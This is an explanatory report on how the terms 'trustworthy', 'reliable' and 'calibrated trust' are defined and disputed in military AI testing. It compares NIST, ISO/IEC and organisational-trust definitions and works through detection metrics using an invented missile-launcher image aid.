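# What "trustworthy" and "reliable" mean for military AI systems, and why the definitions are disputed

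## What a definition has to do in military testing

Armed forces that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) commonly promise to field only systems that are trustworthy and reliable. This promise covers the whole AI-enabled system, meaning a weapon, vehicle or software tool in which an AI model does part of the work, along with its data, hardware and users. Militaries check the promise through test and evaluation, the formal process of measuring a system and judging whether it is fit to buy and use. Evaluators work from written requirements. They can check a range or a top speed because buyer, builder and tester agree on what those terms mean. They have no such agreement on "trustworthy", and "reliable" has an engineering meaning that does not fit AI models well.

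### A center for measuring trust

In August 2023 the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) announced a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, or CaTE. The department's research and engineering office sponsors the center, and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University runs it. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*, Kim Sablon, the department's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said the center was meant to produce a standard method for supplying evidence that a system will behave as claimed, and a way to measure and calibrate trust in teams of people and machines. Sablon also wanted standards that companies could build to. Another report from the same conference, GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*,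 cautioned that even defining a trustworthy and reliable system "could be a challenge".

Carnegie Mellon University, which operates the center, wrote in *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI, so the center had to devise some itself. The Defense Department's *Cognitive Autonomy*, a set of slides from the sponsoring office, lists four strands of work: a framework of metrics, experiments with troops, the education of testers, and ethics and security by design. The experiments were meant to produce the requirements for trust and performance, whereas a program normally writes its requirements first and then tests against them.

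An Army laboratory at the Armaments Center was assigned to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that they measured trust among more than 80 soldiers in table-top games, mock combat and simulations. They wrote a survey specifically for AI weapons, filmed soldiers using real systems in a live exercise, and then built a virtual experiment with the same terrain and controllers. Because this kind of survey measures how soldiers feel about a weapon, someone must also test the weapon itself to learn whether that feeling is justified.

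The center's status in 2026 is not clear from public sources. It started with about $20 million, which Sablon expected to last through fiscal year 2024, and funding for 2025 was only a hope. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) presented the Army laboratory's continuing work on measuring soldiers' trust in March 2025, and the center's guidebook for autonomous weapons came out that April. Sablon had also suggested that the department's Chief Digital and AI Office might carry the effort further. That office has been under research and engineering since August 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

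### Three kinds of military AI, and one example

GAO counted 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. Three broad kinds of system cover most of what matters for definitions, and they differ in how a tester can tell a good output from a bad one.

Image recognisers find and label things in pictures and video. The best-known American one is Maven, which began in 2017. According to GAO, it detects and identifies objects in imagery and points analysts to unusual activity. A tester who knows whether a picture contains a given vehicle can mark the output right or wrong.

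In autonomous vehicles and weapons, the model's output is an action. In August 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory said that AI had flown its XQ-58A Valkyrie drone, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* puts the fiscal 2026 request at $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft. A single turn by a drone is rarely right or wrong on its own, so the tester has to judge the long series of choices it belongs to.

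Language-model assistants draft text and plans, and agents built on the same models carry out multi-step tasks. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes an experiment at Fort Irwin, California, with COA-GPT, software that helps staff work out courses of action. Two very different plans may both be sound, so testers can't score a plan against a single correct answer. They need judges, who may disagree.

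Official guidance is thinnest for systems whose answers are hardest to grade. The Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the main American handbook for engineers who test military AI systems, left generative AI to later editions, along with a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, a method of training models to make sequences of choices.

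The meanings of "trustworthy" and "reliable" are easiest to see in an image recogniser. Suppose an army buys an AI aid for analysts who search drone images for missile launchers. The drone sends its images to a ground station. A model draws a box around anything that resembles a launcher and adds a confidence score. The analyst confirms or dismisses each box and passes confirmed sightings to headquarters. The aid doesn't fire weapons or choose targets, but its mistakes can still be serious. A launcher it misses may go on to fire, and a farm lorry it marks may end up on a target list if the analyst agrees.

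Testers could even disagree about whether this system includes the analyst. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, defines an AI-enabled system as a computer system, which excludes the analyst, but it also treats human-machine teaming as part of testers' work. If the analyst is excluded, a tester could pass the aid without watching anyone use it.

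### Five words that come apart

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a given set of cases. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function without failure, for a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure would have bad consequences. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves that trust from a given person for a given task. What else the definition of trustworthiness should include is disputed. Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can and cannot do.

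The launcher aid can have one of these properties and lack another. It may mark images very accurately but be unreliable because its software freezes halfway through a night shift. Or it may run for weeks without crashing but mark grain silos as launchers. Whether it is reliable in that second case depends on whether the requirement counts a wrong mark as a failure, which the general definition does not specify.

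Analysts' trust in an aid can also differ from its trustworthiness. Those who saw it do well over open desert may go on trusting it over forest, where it does badly. A different crew, embarrassed once by a false alarm, may ignore an aid that is worth consulting. Even calibrated trust doesn't show that a system is good. An analyst who knows that the aid fails in snow, and disregards it there, has judged it correctly, but the aid still fails in snow. Data on how well users' trust is calibrated can help a program assess its training and screen design, but the program still needs to report how many launchers the aid finds.

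### Developmental and operational testing

Militaries test a system in two main ways. In developmental testing, engineers find out whether it meets its specification. For the launcher aid, they would run the model on stored images with known contents, count the errors, heat and shake the ground station, and cut the data link to see how the software recovers. In operational testing, evaluators find out whether the system works for real users in realistic conditions. The Defense Department instruction that governs this work, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires evaluators to use a version representative of what the force will field, put trained operators at the controls, and cover the natural environments, threats and targets expected in use, including relevant extremes. For the launcher aid, army analysts would work a full shift with images that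 include bad weather, camouflage and decoys.

A model that helps analysts find launchers in images can pass the engineers' tests and still fail in use. It may detect launchers as often as the contract requires but draw so many boxes that a tired analyst starts dismissing them without checking.

Operational testers report their findings under standing headings. "Effectiveness" is how well a unit accomplishes its mission with the system. "Suitability" is whether the force can keep the system in use, including its reliability, maintenance, safety, training and how well the controls fit the people who use them. The department adds survivability and lethality where they apply. Reliability is already covered under suitability, and testers have decades of practice in assessing it. Trustworthiness is not one of the headings, so anyone who wants a finding on it must either break it into parts that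 belong under effectiveness or suitability, or persuade the testers to report on something new.

Nobody needed to define trust for earlier technology. The National Academies describe how aircrews came to trust the hardware and software in their cockpits. Through developmental, operational and follow-on tests, and through long use, people learned how the equipment could fail, how to recognize a fault and what to do about it. Trust followed from that knowledge without anyone writing it into a contract. Such knowledge is harder to build for AI because the equipment changes faster and its failures are harder to list.

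### From a policy word to a decision

A word such as "trustworthy" first appears in a statement of official principles and eventually has to inform a decision to field the launcher aid or send it back. Before that decision, somebody turns the word into a written requirement, picks a measure, sets a threshold and runs a test.

A policy term can cause trouble if the offices that receive it read it differently. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, slides for the Pentagon's developmental-testing office, warn that people often confuse or misquote the definitions of trust and trustworthiness. They offer a pair of definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, which they say the department now follows. But the definition of trustworthiness they quote comes from information security and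 concerns how far a system will keep its information confidential, intact and available in the face of threats. A well-secured launcher aid could meet that definition even if it never found a launcher. The metric they propose covers much more, scoring the choices a team makes while building the system. SEI (2023), in the notice for a webcast, made trustworthiness depend on the confidence of end users. Read literally, that would make the same launcher aid less trustworthy when a sceptical analyst was using it.

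The department wants program requirements to be "measurable and testable", in the words of its operational-testing instruction. "The aid shall give trustworthy detections" is neither, because a contractor could claim to have met it with almost any evidence. The developmental-testing guidebook also requires that testers be able to build a workable test program around the requirement. "Shall find launchers in all terrain and weather" does not allow this, because a tester could check any one combination of terrain and weather but never all of them. Gaps in requirements also cost money. Pomales and Charnetzki advise testers to test hardware to the limits the program has stated, or to run it until it fails if the program has stated none.

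A requirement then needs a measurable quantity to stand in for the word. For detections, this might be the share of real launchers that the aid marks. Trust is harder to measure, and the Pentagon's AI office has asked industry for help. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*, the department "needs a comprehensive way to measure user trust". A team with a vague word and a deadline will tend to measure what is easy, such as whether analysts say they like the aid. It is also disputed whether the usual measures target the right quality. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces should look beyond the model's reliability to how well it fits the thinking of the people it works with. An evaluator could act on that only after someone had specified what good fit looks like in an analyst's work and how to measure it.

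Testers still cannot use the measure to pass or fail a system until someone sets a threshold. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Needs Trustworthy AI to Support Warfighters* (2023), Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that regulators cannot simply name the "level of trust score" a system must reach in a given domain, because the science of measurement needed for such a score is missing. Unless the threshold is set in advance, the program office can look at the launcher aid's results and then decide that they are good enough.

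Testers need the definition to decide which cases to run, because they cannot run them all. Generalising from the tested cases to others is risky for reasons the guidebook gives: a model's outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter them, its workings are often opaque, it has a vast number of internal settings, and its behaviour depends in complicated ways on its training data. If the definition of "reliable" states no conditions, a system could meet it by passing a test over clear desert at noon, even though that result would not show whether the system works in fog.

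Finally, a definition has to support decisions. The department requires a plan, called an integrated decision support key, that sets out what data each decision in a purchase will need, and how much. An official deciding whether to approve the launcher aid for a winter deployment needs the results for snow. A finding of "trustworthy" that does not specify the task, users or conditions does not provide those results, and two officials could read the same report and reach opposite decisions. The finding also has to specify the version of the model, because retraining produces a new version that, according to the National Academies, needs its own evaluation. The aid that reaches the analysts may be several versions later than the one tested.

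## Why "trustworthy" has no single accepted meaning

Published definitions of "trustworthy" mostly take one of three forms. Some list the properties that a trustworthy system has, some equate trustworthiness with meeting people's expectations, and others describe a relation between a person, a system and a goal the person wants to reach. An evaluator's verdict on a system can depend on which form they use.

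The following facts about the launcher aid are invented to make the comparison easier. Over open desert, the aid marks 92 of every 100 launchers, and the army's contract required 90. Over forest, it marks only 55. It does not show what in the image prompted it to draw each box. The contractor knew about the forest results before delivery and did not tell the analysts.

### A list of properties

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one of the best-known lists in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics. The table briefly defines each one and gives one way it might apply to the launcher aid.

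| Characteristic | Meaning | For the launcher aid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does its intended job and keeps doing it | It finds launchers where the army will use it, for a whole shift |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | A wrong mark does not lead to a strike on a farm lorry |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised users and withstands unexpected events | An enemy cannot tamper with the training images, and a lost data link does not disable the ground station |
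| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results | Records show which model version drew a box and who confirmed it |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means for their task | The analyst can see which shapes prompted a box |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | The army limits what it keeps from images of civilians |
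| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination | It does not mark one region's farm vehicles far more often than another's |

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. The aid is therefore untrustworthy over forest, whatever its other merits, if the unit there needs it to find most launchers. The answer is less clear over desert, where the aid finds enough launchers but explains nothing. It would probably still rate poorly, because NIST counts accurate but opaque systems as undesirable and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

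But NIST cautions that the seven characteristics rarely all apply in one setting, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. One official might pass the aid, reasoning that explanations matter little because a trained analyst can verify a box by looking at the image. A colleague could fail the same aid without either of them misreading the framework.

The list also includes no rule for weighing one item against another. Suppose the contractor offers a second model that finds only 85 launchers in 100 over desert but highlights the shapes that led to each box. NIST recognises that organisations may have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. According to NIST, analysis can reveal how large such a trade-off is, but the decision depends on the values at stake in the setting.

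Even within NIST, "trustworthy" has more than one meaning. The information-security definition that Pomales and Charnetzki quote covers only part of "secure and resilient," one of the seven characteristics in this framework. A program that cites "the NIST definition" without naming the document could therefore mean either that narrower definition or all seven characteristics.

### Meeting expectations

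ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It notes that verifying includes measuring and demonstrating with objective evidence. Testers already work in a similar way from written requirements.

By this definition, the launcher aid is trustworthy over desert, because the army expected it to find 90 of every 100 launchers and it found 92 in a test. Its lack of explanations counts against it only if somebody expected them. An official who failed the aid under NIST's list because it was opaque could therefore pass it under this definition on the same evidence.

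If trustworthiness means meeting expectations, it can change while the system stays the same. The aid becomes untrustworthy if a salesman persuades the army to expect it to find 98 launchers in 100, and trustworthy if the army lowers its expectation to 50, even over forest, where the aid misses nearly half of them. Requiring that success be "verifiable" prevents unsupported claims, but it doesn't prevent a buyer from expecting too little.

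Expectations can also conflict. A commander who fears a missile attack wants the aid to miss nothing, while an analyst at the end of a night shift wants few false boxes. Engineers can usually adjust a detector to draw more boxes, which helps the commander but burdens the analyst, or fewer, which does the opposite. The definition refers to "stakeholders" in the plural, but neither it nor its notes give a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

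ISO/IEC also lists fifteen properties as examples of what stakeholders might expect. The list includes usability and controllability, which are not among NIST's seven headings, but omits fairness and explainability. The two documents still share some wording, because NIST took its definitions of accuracy, robustness and safety from the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

Some of the fifteen words have two definitions because different technical fields use them differently. Under the governance definition of resilience, for example, a resilient thing can resist a disruptive event, adapt to it or recover quickly. Under the systems definition, it keeps its functions under change and degrades gracefully when it must. Suppose the launcher aid's ground station stops working entirely when the data link fails but is working again two minutes later. It could meet the governance definition because it recovered quickly,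 but it did not degrade gracefully, as the systems definition requires. BSI, the British standards body, lists ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness. Vocabulary* (2022) as current but under review, so some of these entries may change.

European law offers a stricter version of the same approach. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) interpret the European Union's AI Act as treating a system as trustworthy if it functions correctly in its context of use, meaning that it continues to comply with explicit requirements derived from ethical principles and set in advance. The Act does not cover systems built solely for military use, but Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that organisations outside its scope could adopt its scheme voluntarily. Written requirements are harder to change than expectations, but they can still omit something important. If the launcher aid's requirements don't mention forest,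 the aid could comply with all of them and still fail the crew that flies over forest.

### A relation between a person, a system and a goal

Research on organisations produced a different approach, which starts from the person who has to decide whether to trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, proposed a model that researchers have since carried over to technology. Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, restate it and apply it to AI. Trust, in this model, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, for a particular task, when one cannot monitor or control that party. Trustworthiness is the trusting person's assessment of the other party on three points:

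- **Ability** is how good the other party is at the task.
- **Benevolence** is how far it looks after the trusting person's interests.
- **Integrity** is how consistently it follows values that the trusting person accepts.

An AI system's perceived benevolence and integrity can differ. Singh and Mayer give the example of a bank whose AI favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who object to such discrimination may see the AI as benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity. The launcher aid could be judged in a similar way. If the army tunes it to miss as few launchers as possible, even though it then marks more farm lorries, soldiers within missile range may see it as benevolent towards them. A soldier who thinks the army owes more care to farmers could agree and still rate the aid low on integrity.

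A desert analyst who learns that the contractor kept silent about the forest results may still rate the aid's ability highly but lower their rating of its suppliers' integrity. The silence might also fall under NIST's transparency heading. Under the ISO/IEC definition, it would matter only if somebody had expected disclosure.

Another analyst, who never hears about the forest results, may rate the aid highly on all three points. Under this model, trustworthiness is what the analyst perceives, so it can be higher when the analyst knows less. The model is therefore useful for explaining why people do or don't trust a system, but risky as a basis for deciding whether to buy one.

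Testers in the American defence establishment have proposed a relational definition that avoids this problem. Razin and Alexander (2024) wrote *Developing AI Trust* from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, and the Pentagon's operational-testing office, for the test community. *Developing AI Trust* defines trust as a state in which a person gives something else power over some of their goals, believing they could not have achieved those goals better alone. Trustworthiness is then "how well a system allows the trustor to accomplish their goals". It is a property of the system, but it varies with the person's goals, the environment, the constraints and the level of risk.

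By this definition, the aid is trustworthy for the desert crew and untrustworthy for the forest crew, whatever either crew believes. A high accuracy score would not be enough to make it trustworthy. Razin and Alexander describe a system that is 93 per cent accurate at something other than what the operator needs, and they judge it unsuitable for that user and task. An aid that correctly marks launchers, including wrecked ones, would be unsuitable in the same way for an analyst who needs to know which launchers can still fire.

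They also split measurement into two questions. The first is whether the system can fulfil the goals of its designer, operator and commander when people deploy it correctly. The second is whether its intended operators can deploy it correctly. A tester could answer the first from stored images, but would need to have analysts use the system to answer the second.

The form of a definition also affects how an evaluator combines the results. Singh and Mayer cross ability, benevolence and integrity with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency to make a grid of twelve cells, each with questions about the system. They suggest summing across rows or columns to measure trustworthiness, which lets a high score for ability make up for a low one for integrity. NIST's description of trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic rules this out. Two evaluators who agreed on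 every individual score could therefore still disagree about how trustworthy the system is overall.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would reject all of these definitions because they doubt that "trustworthy" can describe a machine. They start by distinguishing trust from reliance. Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will work, as people do with shelves and alarm clocks. Many philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else.

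Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s shaped the modern debate, thought that what trust adds to reliance is a belief in the other person's goodwill. Her best-known illustration is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never taken on responsibility for their clocks. Karen Jones later argued that the added element is responsiveness, meaning that a trustworthy person treats someone's dependence on them as a reason to do what that person is counting on them to do.

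One argument holds that machines cannot be trusted. Trusting something, as opposed to relying on it, means expecting goodwill or responsiveness from it, and only something with motives can offer either. An image model has no motives, and it would draw the same box around the same shape whether or not an analyst's life depended on the result. An analyst can therefore rely on the launcher aid but cannot trust it, so the aid can at most be called reliable. The philosopher Mark Ryan made a similar argument in 2020 against the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI.

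The argument reflects a practical worry about responsibility. If an analyst confirms a farm lorry as a launcher and later explains that they "trusted the aid", the phrase makes the aid sound like a colleague who let them down and draws attention away from the contractor who built the model, the officials who accepted it and the commander who acted on the sighting.

One reply is to accept that models lack motives and look for trustworthiness in something larger than the model. Singh and Mayer concede that integrity is hard to find in a purely technical object, and benevolence harder still. People can always describe a machine as if it had a mind, for example by saying that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold, but Singh and Mayer argue that this habit hides what people and organisations contribute to the machine's behaviour. They therefore assess the technology together with the organisation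 that uses it, which can respect or neglect other people's interests. This approach keeps the word "trustworthy" and answers the worry about blame. However, the evaluator has to examine the conduct of the contractor and the army as well as the performance of the aid, and that conduct is hard to examine on a test range.

Another reply is that the philosophers' definition of trust is too narrow. Razin and Alexander point out that people speak of trusting pets, tools and machines. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that one kind of trust is simply an unquestioning attitude, like a climber's towards a rope. An analyst who has stopped checking the aid's boxes trusts it in this sense, without any view about its motives. A tester can also observe signs of this kind of trust, such as how often the analyst looks again before confirming a box.

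Razin and Alexander still leave some role for motives. One of their three types of trust is the expectation that the trusted party supports or shares one's goal. They explain that when the trusted party is a machine, any shared understanding of the mission belongs as much to its creators as to the system, so the people behind the machine still matter.

A last option is to treat "trustworthy" as a technical term. Ferrario and Hatherley read correct functioning under the AI Act as "a regulatory proxy for trustworthiness". Regulators can define a proxy however they like, but a critic can reasonably ask why they don't call it compliance.

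The sceptics are right that no test will find goodwill in an image model. Their argument may be weaker for a language-model assistant, because an officer can tell it that lives depend on the plan, and its output may change as a result. The assistant may then be treating someone's dependence as a reason, or it may only be imitating that. Telling these apart is harder than answering any question the launcher aid raises.

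The dispute matters less to an evaluator than its length suggests, because both sides would want the army to measure how many launchers the aid finds and in what conditions. The distinction between trust and reliance is still useful, because people often rely on things they don't trust. Singh and Mayer note that someone may rely on a technology merely because they have no alternative. An analyst who has to search ten thousand images before dawn will use the aid whether or not they trust it, so heavy use would not be evidence of trust.

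### How much disagreement there is

The most common evidence of confusion is the large number of definitions, though different wordings can express the same idea. Razin and Alexander report more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology in the academic literature, a figure they take from a 2014 work by David Gefen. They add that a dozen academic fields study trust, each with its own approach. But they also see researchers converging on three main types of trust, based on capability, integrity and benevolence, which closely match Mayer's three points.

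The largest study of usage comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) searched the titles and abstracts of 2,324,124 AI papers published between 2010 and 2021 for 13 keywords, nearly all drawn from NIST's framework. They found at least one keyword in 322,209 papers, or about 14 per cent. Razin and Alexander misreport this result as 14 per cent of 322,000 papers.

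A paper counted towards the 14 per cent if it contained the word "reliable" in any sense, so the figure is not the share of AI research that deals with trustworthiness. To find out what authors meant, Probasco and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all. More than half of the "reliability" papers used the word roughly as NIST does, but about a third were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. About half of the "security" papers applied AI to security problems, and eight more mentioned security only in passing, such as a paper on monitoring crops that referred to food security. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense, for a normal component of a model, and the remaining third used it to mean racial or gender bias.

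Much of this apparent disagreement comes from applying the same term to different objects. A researcher who uses AI to guard a computer network and one who guards an AI model from attack can mean the same thing by "security". Officials who count keywords to see where research is advancing could therefore be misled. "Explainability" and "interpretability" are closer to a true conflict of definitions. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means, Amazon's definitions are nearly the reverse, and some researchers treat the words as synonyms. Two suppliers could deliver quite different products under a contract that required an "interpretable" launcher aid.

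The study is a limited measure of confusion. It does not claim that its 650 papers represent the whole field, and it searched only in English. It also took NIST's wording as the standard, so it could show how far researchers depart from NIST's definitions but not whether those definitions are the right ones.

In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared official documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They annotated ten of the documents by hand and found six terms that all five countries use.

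| Term | What the five share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | People must answer for harm that AI causes | Australia, Canada and Japan call for human intervention. Only Canada and the UK specify who is responsible when government agencies use AI |
| Explainability | People should be able to understand AI systems or their decisions | Japan provides explanations case by case. Australia includes the public in the audience. The UK includes auditors and staff whose decisions the AI supports |
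| Fairness | AI should treat people fairly | Canada relies on fair procedure. The other four discuss discrimination, and only Japan lists protected categories |
| Privacy | Privacy needs protection | Only the US links it to intellectual property. Only the UK specifies collecting as little data as necessary |
| Security | Governments should manage security as a risk | Australia, the UK and the US discuss malicious attacks. Canada and Japan do not |
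| Transparency | People should know when they are dealing with AI | Canada exempts systems whose effects are brief and reversible |

Reliability is not among the six, although it was the most common of the keywords in research papers. Accountability, which is prominent in the policy documents, was the least common, with 276 papers in 2021 against 14,812 for reliability. Governments and researchers seem to focus on different parts of the subject.

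CSET's *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* warns that the national differences could "substantially affect interoperability", along with trade and the development of international norms. In the group's 2024 conference paper, however, Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that the differences are real but "do not represent substantial disagreements" about the common principles, and that the countries could overcome them.

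Both descriptions can be true, because they apply at different levels of detail. Five governments can easily agree that AI should be explainable. They have more to argue about once an engineer needs to know whether the explanation is for the operator, an auditor or the public, since each would need a different product. Agreement on principles therefore helps diplomats draft a joint statement but is of limited help to a tester. None of the ten documents is a military rule. Canada's directive, for example, deals with administrative decisions about members of the public. Allies who wanted to share the launcher aid could not take an agreed test from these texts, and the documents from two of the five countries do not discuss attacks on AI, which any army would have to consider.

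### Disagreements about words, values and stakeholders

One way to sort these disputes is to restate them without the disputed word. If two people describe what they want from the launcher aid without saying "trustworthy" and find that they want the same thing, their disagreement was verbal. The reversed meanings of "explainable" and "interpretable" are a verbal disagreement, and so is the difference between NIST's information-security definition and its AI framework. Much of the philosophical dispute is also verbal, except for the question of whether an evaluator should examine the contractor's conduct. Razin and Alexander recommend that the test community adopt a single shared glossary, which would deal with most verbal disagreements if people used it.

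Shared definitions would not settle disagreements about values. Two officials may define "fair" and "accurate" the same way but disagree about how many launchers they would accept missing to avoid wrongly marking farmers. "Fair" is especially difficult because, as Razin and Alexander note, it has several mathematical definitions, many of them provably incompatible. Testers can measure the effects of each choice, but someone with authority has to make it.

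Politics can also change which values are on the list. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, and a revision is in progress. If the revision weakened the fairness characteristic, an aid that marks one region's farm vehicles more often than another's could receive a better verdict without any change to the model.

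Other disagreements are about whose needs count. NIST accepts that a system's developer may see the characteristics differently from the organisation that deploys it. Razin and Alexander go further and say that different people need different evidence. A developmental tester needs to see more of the algorithm than an operator does. The operator needs to know what the system is for and when to expect it to work, and the public may care most about whether it is fair. A report on the launcher aid could satisfy one group and be useless to the others.

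This kind of disagreement is easy to overlook because each group can assume "trustworthy" means meeting its own needs. The aid works for the desert crew, but the forest crew would call it dangerous, and the commander of both has to decide whether to issue it to one, both or neither. Villagers beneath the drone's flight path have an interest in how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but this will affect the verdict only if whoever writes the requirement counts them as stakeholders.

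## Accuracy and the system's stated confidence

Accuracy lumps missed launchers together with wrongly marked lorries, so testers first sort the aid's outputs into four outcomes.

| | The vehicle is a launcher | The vehicle is something else |
|---|---|---|
| The aid marks it | Hit | False alarm |
| The aid does not mark it | Miss | Correct rejection |

They then count the vehicles in each cell and calculate four measures.

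| Measure | Formula | For the launcher aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all vehicles | Share of all vehicles that it gets right |
| Recall | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | Share of real launchers that it marks |
| Precision | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | Share of its marks that are right |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections) | Share of other vehicles that it marks by mistake |

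The Defense Department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, defines accuracy, recall and precision in this way and tells programs to include such measures in their test strategies. Some engineers use "false-alarm rate" to mean the number of false alarms per hour or per image, and others use it to mean the share of alarms that are false, so a requirement that uses the term should include the formula.

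Correct rejections are hard to count for a model that draws boxes, because every image contains countless places where the model drew nothing. Counting vehicles avoids this problem. Many researchers have left correct rejections out. MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that American defence laboratories released in the late 1990s, includes a decoy object, but the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) found that the vast majority of studies omitted it. Those studies could not show whether a model would correctly reject the decoy.

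### Why an accurate aid can give mostly false alarms

Suppose the aid marks 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly marks 5 per cent of other vehicles. Drones photograph 10,000 vehicles in a region that contains 100 launchers, and another 10,000 in a region that contains 2,000. (These figures are invented too.)

| | 100 launchers | 2,000 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 1,900 |
| Misses | 5 | 100 |
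| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Correct rejections | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Total alarms | 590 | 2,300 |
| Precision | 16% | 83% |

The aid is 95 per cent accurate in both regions. In the first, only 95 of its 590 alarms are right, so the analyst has to dismiss about five for every one they confirm. In the second, about five alarms in six are right. The model is the same, but the first region has so many ordinary vehicles that mistaking even a small share of them for launchers produces more false alarms than there are launchers.

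A tool that never raised an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate in the first region, because 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles there are not launchers. It would be more accurate than the aid but would find no launchers. The Defense Department's guidebook for developmental testers gives a similar example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would almost never be wrong but would be useless.

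Precision depends on the share of vehicles that are launchers, p:

precision = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

An evaluator can use this formula to work out how accurate a system must be for a given mission. If the army wants four alarms in five to be right in the first region, and recall stays at 95 per cent, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.24 per cent, which would reduce the number of false alarms from 495 to about 24.

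Testers want many launchers in the test set because small numbers give uncertain results. An aid that finds 95 launchers out of 100 could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 89 to 98 per cent. But a test set with a high share of launchers gives a higher precision than the army will see where launchers are rare. Recall and the false-alarm rate are more likely to hold in the field, provided that the vehicles in the test look like those in the field. The evaluator can then use these two rates in the formula to calculate precision for the share of launchers that the army expects to meet.

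The ROC curve plots the aid's recall against its false-alarm rate for each confidence score that engineers could set as the minimum for drawing a box, so it shows how many extra false alarms come with each extra hit. Some programs prefer a single number, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The aid's F1 score is 0.28 in the first region and 0.88 in the second. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but the Defense Department's guidebook warns that they are not equally important in most real missions. It asks testers to check that the measure reflects what the troops need, which generally means talking to them.

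### Where the test images come from

An accuracy figure describes a model's performance on one set of images. The Defense Department's manual requires programs to divide their data into four sets, partly to prevent developers from evaluating their own models.

| Data | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers use it to train the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and adjust the settings that control training | Developers and testers |
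| Test | Both sides use it to assess the trained model consistently | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers use it to evaluate operational performance | Testers only |

The independent set must share no items with the other three. It must represent operational conditions, mix familiar kinds of examples with new ones, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. Under the manual, the set should also grow over time. Like the guidebook, the manual leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning for a later update.

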